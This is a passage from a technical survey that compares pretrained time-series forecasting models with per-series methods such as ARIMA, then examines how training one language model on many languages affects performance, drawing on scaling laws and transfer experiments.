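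Google's TimesFM-3, introduced on August 31 (Jain and Sen, 2026, *TimesFM-3*), has 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion time points, or about 3,000 per parameter. A local method that fits three parameters to 100 months of data has about 33 time points per parameter. By the logic of the bounds, a pretrained model can be very complex and still have little variance, although many of its time points are related to each other and some are synthetic.

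On public benchmarks these models usually beat per-series methods. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that three of them had a lower error than every statistical method listed in a snapshot of the GIFT-Eval benchmark. They also did better on *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), which uses ten data sets from live sources. The gain depends on the data. In *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), three pretrained models had errors of about 3.9% on a strongly seasonal data set, against 14% for ARIMA. For the price of SPY, a fund that tracks American shares, the best pretrained model had a one-step-ahead error of 0.80%, compared with 0.79% for a random walk.

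### Test series in the training data

A pretrained model may have been trained on the test data, an advantage that a per-series method can't have. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced 401 data sets through 22 published models and found that only 6% had never been used to train any of them. For example, two models were pretrained on a data set of Australian electricity demand that served as a zero-shot test for two others. Many data sets also circulate under several names or in rescaled versions, which makes overlaps hard to spot.

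Leakage can also be indirect. A model trained on German share prices through the crash of early 2020 may forecast American shares over the same weeks better than it could forecast a new crash, because its training data already contains the shape of the 2020 crash.

Benchmarks mostly rely on developers to disclose such overlaps. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) requires contributors to report them for each of its 100 tasks, because nobody has a reliable way to detect them from outside.

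The overlaps show that leakage is possible, but not that it changes the ranking. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, measured the effect of leakage on Chronos, Amazon's family of pretrained models. They compared the models' performance on daily rainfall records that match the Chronos training files value by value with their performance on records from nearby gauges that are not in the files. The models did slightly worse on the records from their own training data. After adjusting for how hard each record is to forecast, they ruled out that having a record in the training data lowers the loss by more than about 5%.

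The result may not carry over to popular benchmarks. The researchers estimate that each day of these records appeared only about once in Chronos's training. When they added copies of a series to the training data of several models, most models forecast it measurably better only after 8 to 80 exposures. A data set that circulates in many versions could be repeated that often. To measure indirect leakage, Meyer and colleagues trained a small network with and without overlapping related series and found that its error changed by about 12% on average.

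### Where per-series models still win

Simulated series avoid the problem because they didn't exist when the model was trained. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, generated 7,200 series from nine known processes, with 24 to 200 observations each, and forecast the next 12 steps. TimesFM-3 had the lowest error in 16 of the 36 combinations of process and length, and a per-series method did in the other 20. TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times the lowest, whereas every per-series method had an error at least 2.2 times the lowest in at least one combination.

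The amount of data per series mattered most for seasonal data. On monthly series from a seasonal ARIMA process, automatic ARIMA's error was 21 to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's when each series had 48 or more observations. With only 24 observations, automatic ARIMA never chose a seasonal model, and TimesFM-3's error was 42% lower. Repeating the previous year's values beat TimesFM-3 at every length, but that method was given the season length and TimesFM-3 was not.

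The same pattern appears in real data. Ebrahim and colleagues forecast 1,000 monthly series from M4 and limited how much of each series' history the methods could use. The combination in the table averages the forecasts of automatic ARIMA, exponential smoothing and theta, each fitted to every series separately.

| Observations used | TimesFM-3 | Automatic ARIMA | Per-series combination |
|---|---|---|---|
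| Last 24 | 1.046 | 1.175 | 1.096 |
| Last 48 | 0.961 | 1.019 | 0.955 |
| Last 96 | 0.942 | 0.979 | 0.947 |
| All (median 281) | 0.929 | 0.939 | 0.929 |

The pretrained model is more accurate when each series is short, and the per-series combination matches it at 48 observations. With full histories, four entries from the 2018 competition were more accurate than any of the pretrained models tested. Two of them mixed local and global parts. One learned from all series how to weight several per-series forecasts, and the other combined exponential smoothing for each series with a neural network. *MetaARIMA* (2026) also uses other series, in its case to choose the form of an ARIMA model, which it then fits to one series. It ranked first or second on two of three monthly data sets, behind or tied with the pretrained model Chronos-2 and ahead of TimesFM.

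A pretrained model can also be biased towards the kinds of series in its training data. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* finds that zero-shot accuracy depends strongly on the domains covered in pretraining. In one of Ebrahim and colleagues' simulations, a growth process levelled off near 200 before the forecast began and stayed there, but TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 after 48 steps. Repeating the last value gave about an eighth of TimesFM-3's error. Nobody has established why the model's forecast fell.

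FRED-MD, one of the exceptions in 2021, remains difficult for global models. Ebrahim and colleagues forecast 101 of its series from January 2025 to June 2026, after TimesFM-3's documented training data ends. Automatic ARIMA had the lowest average error, 0.540, compared with 0.607 for TimesFM-3, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, examined how much training data per-series methods need to overtake pretrained ones. On 16 of 30 data sets, the best pretrained model stayed ahead at every training size. On 6, including FRED-MD, a per-series method was ahead with at most 5% of the data, and on the other 8 it needed at least 20%. They reduced each large collection to a single averaged series and used models older than TimesFM-3, so the counts are a rough guide.

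They also tried to predict a data set's group from its length, seasonality, noise and autocorrelation. The prediction was right for 40% of the data sets, while always guessing the most common group would have been right for 53%. Their one rule is to use a pretrained model while little history is available, if the data set has fewer than 700 training observations and some seasonality. In other cases they recommend a small trial.

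Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, gives similar advice and is more sceptical of the benchmarks. He thinks pretrained models have changed how organisations produce forecasts but have not yet been shown to make them more accurate in general. He mainly objects that many comparisons use badly tuned per-series methods or none at all. Ebrahim and colleagues' comparison, which includes strong combinations, partly supports him, since the pretrained model's lead on M4 disappeared once each series had four years of data.

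## Training one language model on many languages

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the same as for the shops' demand model, with the token that actually came next in place of the customer's choice. If each language is a task, separate estimation means training one model per language, and pooled estimation means training one model on text from many languages.

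A pooled language model can identify the language of a text, so a large enough model can behave differently for each language, as the global forecasting models of the last section could for each task. A pooled average has to be the same for every task. Pooling therefore harms language models mainly when they are too small. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) explains that languages share many parameters but each also needs some of its own, so with enough languages the model runs out of parameters. Researchers call the resulting loss in performance the curse of multilinguality.

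In *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality*, Glocker, Kukk and colleagues (2025) found signs of this division inside models trained on 12 languages and English. They compared the models' internal representations of sentences and their translations. The representations grouped most strongly by language in the first and last layers, and by meaning in the middle layers.

### Ten thousand small models

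Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, trained 1,989 monolingual and 8,454 multilingual language models covering 252 languages. The largest had about 46 million parameters. They used 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens of text in each target language, where enough text was available, and only 28 languages had a billion. For the multilingual models, they kept the amount of target-language text the same and added up to a billion tokens, split equally among the ten most similar or the ten least similar languages with enough data. The multilingual models therefore trained on more text in total.

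Because losses are hard to compare across languages, Chang and colleagues asked how much text a model of the same size, trained only on the target language, would need to reach the multilingual model's loss.

For languages with 1 million tokens, the largest gain came from training the largest model on an additional 100 million tokens in similar languages. This gain was equivalent to having 33% more text in the target language, so about 300 added tokens were equivalent to one token of the target language. The gain was equivalent to 22% more text with dissimilar languages, and only 12% with the smallest model. Adding a billion tokens instead of 100 million reduced the gain.

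For languages that already had a billion tokens, adding another billion from similar languages made performance worse. It hurt the largest model as much as throwing away 63% of the target language's text, and the smallest model as much as throwing away 88%.

Most of these results fit the bias-variance trade-off. Estimates for a language with little training data have high variance, and adding other languages reduces it by enlarging the effective sample. A language with plenty of data has little variance to remove, so the harm from sharing a small model dominates, though it shrinks as the model grows. But languages with plenty of data lost slightly more performance when the added languages were similar to them. If the harm depended on how far apart the languages' best models are, similar languages should do less harm. A shortage of parameters doesn't explain the result either, because similar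 languages should be able to share more of them.

Chang and colleagues expected that a model with enough capacity for tens of large languages would be too big to be practical. Later experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters suggest that the extra capacity needed is modest.

### Which languages help each other

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments and measured how much one language helps another. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 42 billion tokens of a target language. They then trained a second model on equal parts of the target and another language, and counted the tokens it needed to reach the same loss on the target. The transfer score is

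2 − (tokens the bilingual model needed)/(42 billion).

A score of 0 means that the second language made no difference. The bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, and the 42 billion in the target language are as many as the model trained on that language alone needs. Pairs that share a writing system averaged −0.23, which means the bilingual model needs about 47 billion tokens of the target language, 12% more than the single-language model. Pairs with different writing systems averaged −0.39, which corresponds to 20% more.

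Adding a second language therefore hurt slightly on average, but some pairs helped each other, such as Spanish with Portuguese and Catalan, Swedish with Norwegian, and Indonesian with Malay. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Urdu and Pashto had negative scores with every other language. The two scores of a pair had a correlation of −0.11, so help in one direction didn't predict help in the other. French and Spanish helped each other about equally, but the effects between Chinese and Farsi were unequal.

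Most of these scores, including all those for Catalan, Norwegian, Malay, Urdu and Pashto, are predictions. Longpre and colleagues measured about 90 directly, all among ten widely used languages. They predicted the rest from how a multilingual model's loss on one language changed when they continued training it on another. In cross-validation, the predictions explained 85% of the variance in the measured scores.

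Other experiments confirm that language family is only a rough guide. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyLaw*, trained two models on 100 billion tokens each, half of them Chinese. The rest was almost all Spanish for one model and almost all Japanese for the other. The model with Japanese had a much lower loss on Chinese, although the three languages belong to different families. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the many words that Chinese and Japanese share. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on Slavic languages and a large amount of English or Russian. English worked about as well as Russian until it made up more than half of the text, and a mixture of both worked best.

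To predict a model's loss on one language, Longpre and colleagues also count tokens from other languages but give them less weight, like the source examples in the section on sentiment classification. When they counted only the target language's tokens, their formula explained 70% of the variance in the losses of multilingual models not used to fit it. Including the other languages' tokens raised this to 98%.

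Choosing the best mixture is harder. Cao and colleagues trained models on ten languages with a fixed total of 100 billion tokens. The total loss across the ten languages was 24.44 with equal shares, 24.11 with the mixture chosen using their own method, and 25.35 with one chosen using Longpre and colleagues' method. Cao and colleagues ran the other method themselves, so this isn't a neutral test. Even so, the loss with their own method was only 1.4% lower than with equal shares.

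### How many more parameters?

Longpre and colleagues also trained models on up to 50 languages, with equal amounts of text from each, and fitted a formula for the loss on any one of them. With m languages, n tokens per language and W parameters, it is

loss = L₀ + A · m^0.11/W^α + B · m^(−0.04)/n^β,

where L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid and A, B, α and β are positive constants. The second term acts as the bias. More text doesn't reduce it, but more parameters do, and it grows with the number of languages. The third term acts as the variance. It shrinks with more text and, slightly, with more languages.

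In *ATLAS*, a shorter summary for Google's research blog, Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026) apply this to a developer who wants to double the number of languages without raising the loss. The approach that takes the least computation uses 1.18 times as many parameters and 1.66 times as much text in total, or 83% as much text per language. Training computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, so it rises 1.96-fold. Training two separate models, each for half of the languages, would double it. One model therefore saves almost no computation, but it needs 17% less text and has 41% fewer parameters than the two models together.

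Extending the same rule from one language to 50 gives a model about 2.5 times as large, with 35% as much text per language. The other 49 languages reduce variance as much as making each language's sample about 2.9 times as large would, compared with 50 times for pooling 50 identical tasks. These figures are averages over languages, and English gains less from the others than they gain from it.

Several experiments from 2026 also found that adding languages can harm a model of a fixed size:

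- According to *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026), models that read images of text did worse on their first four languages when the researchers added more, even though the data and computation per language stayed the same. A larger model trained on all the languages recovered the loss and also beat a smaller English-only model. An English-only model would probably gain from extra size too, so this doesn't show that English benefits from the other languages.
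- *English is Not All You Need* (2026) covers post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to carry out tasks. Adding languages generally helped or made no difference. The one clear decline came in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on a task that involved calling software functions, after four or five languages.
- *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) tested one small model on converting informal spellings to standard ones. Most languages did best when the model trained on one to four languages, and extra data did not make up for the harm of adding more.

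In theory, a model should also need few extra parameters to handle more languages. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents sentences only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of languages to keep its quality. The models in the paper's experiments still got worse as languages were added, so training doesn't necessarily find such an efficient arrangement.

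### What the comparison holds fixed

In some experiments, every model trains on the same total amount of text, so each added language leaves less for the others. In one experiment by Longpre and colleagues, a model for one language trained on 25 billion tokens, while a model for 50 languages trained on half a billion for each. The loss rose with the number of languages, but part of that rise must come from having less text per language rather than from sharing parameters.

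Foroutan and colleagues compared the two kinds of budget using models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters and 30 languages. With a fixed total of 100 billion tokens, the loss on the non-English languages stayed about the same until English took up 40% of the text, and rose once it took up half or more. They then kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English on top, up to 135 billion tokens. The loss on the other languages barely changed. The higher loss in the first experiment therefore came from removing text in those languages rather than from adding English.

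In another experiment, they raised the number of languages besides English from 25 to 400, with a total of 100 billion tokens, 40 billion of them English. When the other languages had their natural shares of the text, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When small languages had more than their natural share, the loss on English rose from 2.675 with 25 languages to 2.707 with 400. The test with natural shares is an easy one because the rarest languages supply very little text.

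Glocker and colleagues continued training an English model on 12 other languages, either separately or all together, using the same text for each language in both cases. Models trained on one language usually did better on tests of grammar and single sentences. On whole paragraphs, the larger multilingual models often did better for languages with little text. Northern Sámi, which had only 75 million tokens, gained most consistently from the other languages.

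| Comparison | Text in the language tested | Total text | Effect of adding languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Fixed | Grows | Helps small languages, harms large ones |
| Longpre and colleagues, language pairs | Matched | Doubles | Mild harm on average, gains for some related pairs |
| Longpre and colleagues, up to 50 languages | Shrinks | Fixed | Harm, less in larger models |
| Foroutan and colleagues, more English | Shrinks | Fixed | Harm once English reaches half |
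| Foroutan and colleagues, more English | Fixed | Grows | Almost none |
| Glocker and colleagues | Fixed | Grows | Mostly mild harm, gains for Northern Sámi |

The right way to compare monolingual and multilingual models depends on whether computing or text is scarce. A developer with plenty of French text and a limited computing budget has to give up French tokens to train on anything else, so the total number of tokens should be fixed. With the total fixed, a bilingual model beats a French one on French only if its transfer score is above 1, which is far above the averages that Longpre and colleagues found. A developer working on Northern Sámi soon runs out of text and must either add other languages or repeat the same text, so it makes sense to fix the amount of Sámi and let the total grow.

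### What a larger sample doesn't explain

Text in another language can do more than reduce variance. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) studies models trained on a small amount of Arabic, with or without English. The English text reduces variance by limiting overfitting to the Arabic text, and it also teaches abilities that the Arabic text is too small to teach. The loss on unseen Arabic text directly reflects only the first of these effects. In *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026), adding English to a limited amount of German training text raised the average score on German benchmarks from 34.9% to 40.4% at one model size.

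Losses caused by poor data can also be mistaken for a shortage of parameters. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that giving small languages more than their natural share of training did harm because much of their text is noisy. DatologyAI (2026) goes further in *UberWeb*, attributing many reported losses from multilingual training to data quality problems that developers could fix. The company sells data curation, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The two explanations do make different predictions, since a larger model should relieve a shortage of parameters, while cleaner text should help at any model size.

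### Starting from a multilingual model

A developer who wants a model for one language can also continue training an existing multilingual model on that language, much as a device fine-tunes a pooled model in federated learning. Longpre and colleagues compared this with training from scratch. Their multilingual models had already trained on a trillion tokens in 420 languages. About 5% of the tokens were English, and no other language made up more than 1.4%.

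At 2 billion parameters, the model that started from the multilingual one was better at first, but training from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Larger models need more tokens to reach this point. On the fitted curve, it comes at about 200 billion tokens for 2 billion parameters and 500 billion for 8 billion. (The paper prints two different constants for this curve, and these figures use the one that agrees with the measured range.) Longpre and colleagues do not explain why the multilingual start becomes a disadvantage.

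The comparison includes only the tokens used after the multilingual model was trained. This is fair for a developer who can download such a model for free. A developer who had to train it first would need several times as much compute for its trillion tokens as for training a single-language model to the crossover point.

Few languages have enough text to reach that point without repetition. In the collection that Longpre and colleagues used, English has 2.8 trillion tokens, Russian 705 billion and French 363 billion, but Chinese has 125 billion, Hindi 7.9 billion and Swahili 0.77 billion. Reaching 144 billion tokens would take 18 passes through the Hindi text and nearly 190 through the Swahili, and the model learns less from each repetition. For most languages, then, the multilingual model is the better starting point.

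Developers can also enlarge a model before continuing to train it. Glocker and colleagues expanded an English model from 180 to 572 million parameters while preserving what it had learned. When both models trained on the same text, the enlarged one generally did better on languages with plenty of text. On some of the languages with the least text, it did worse unless it had first trained on more English.
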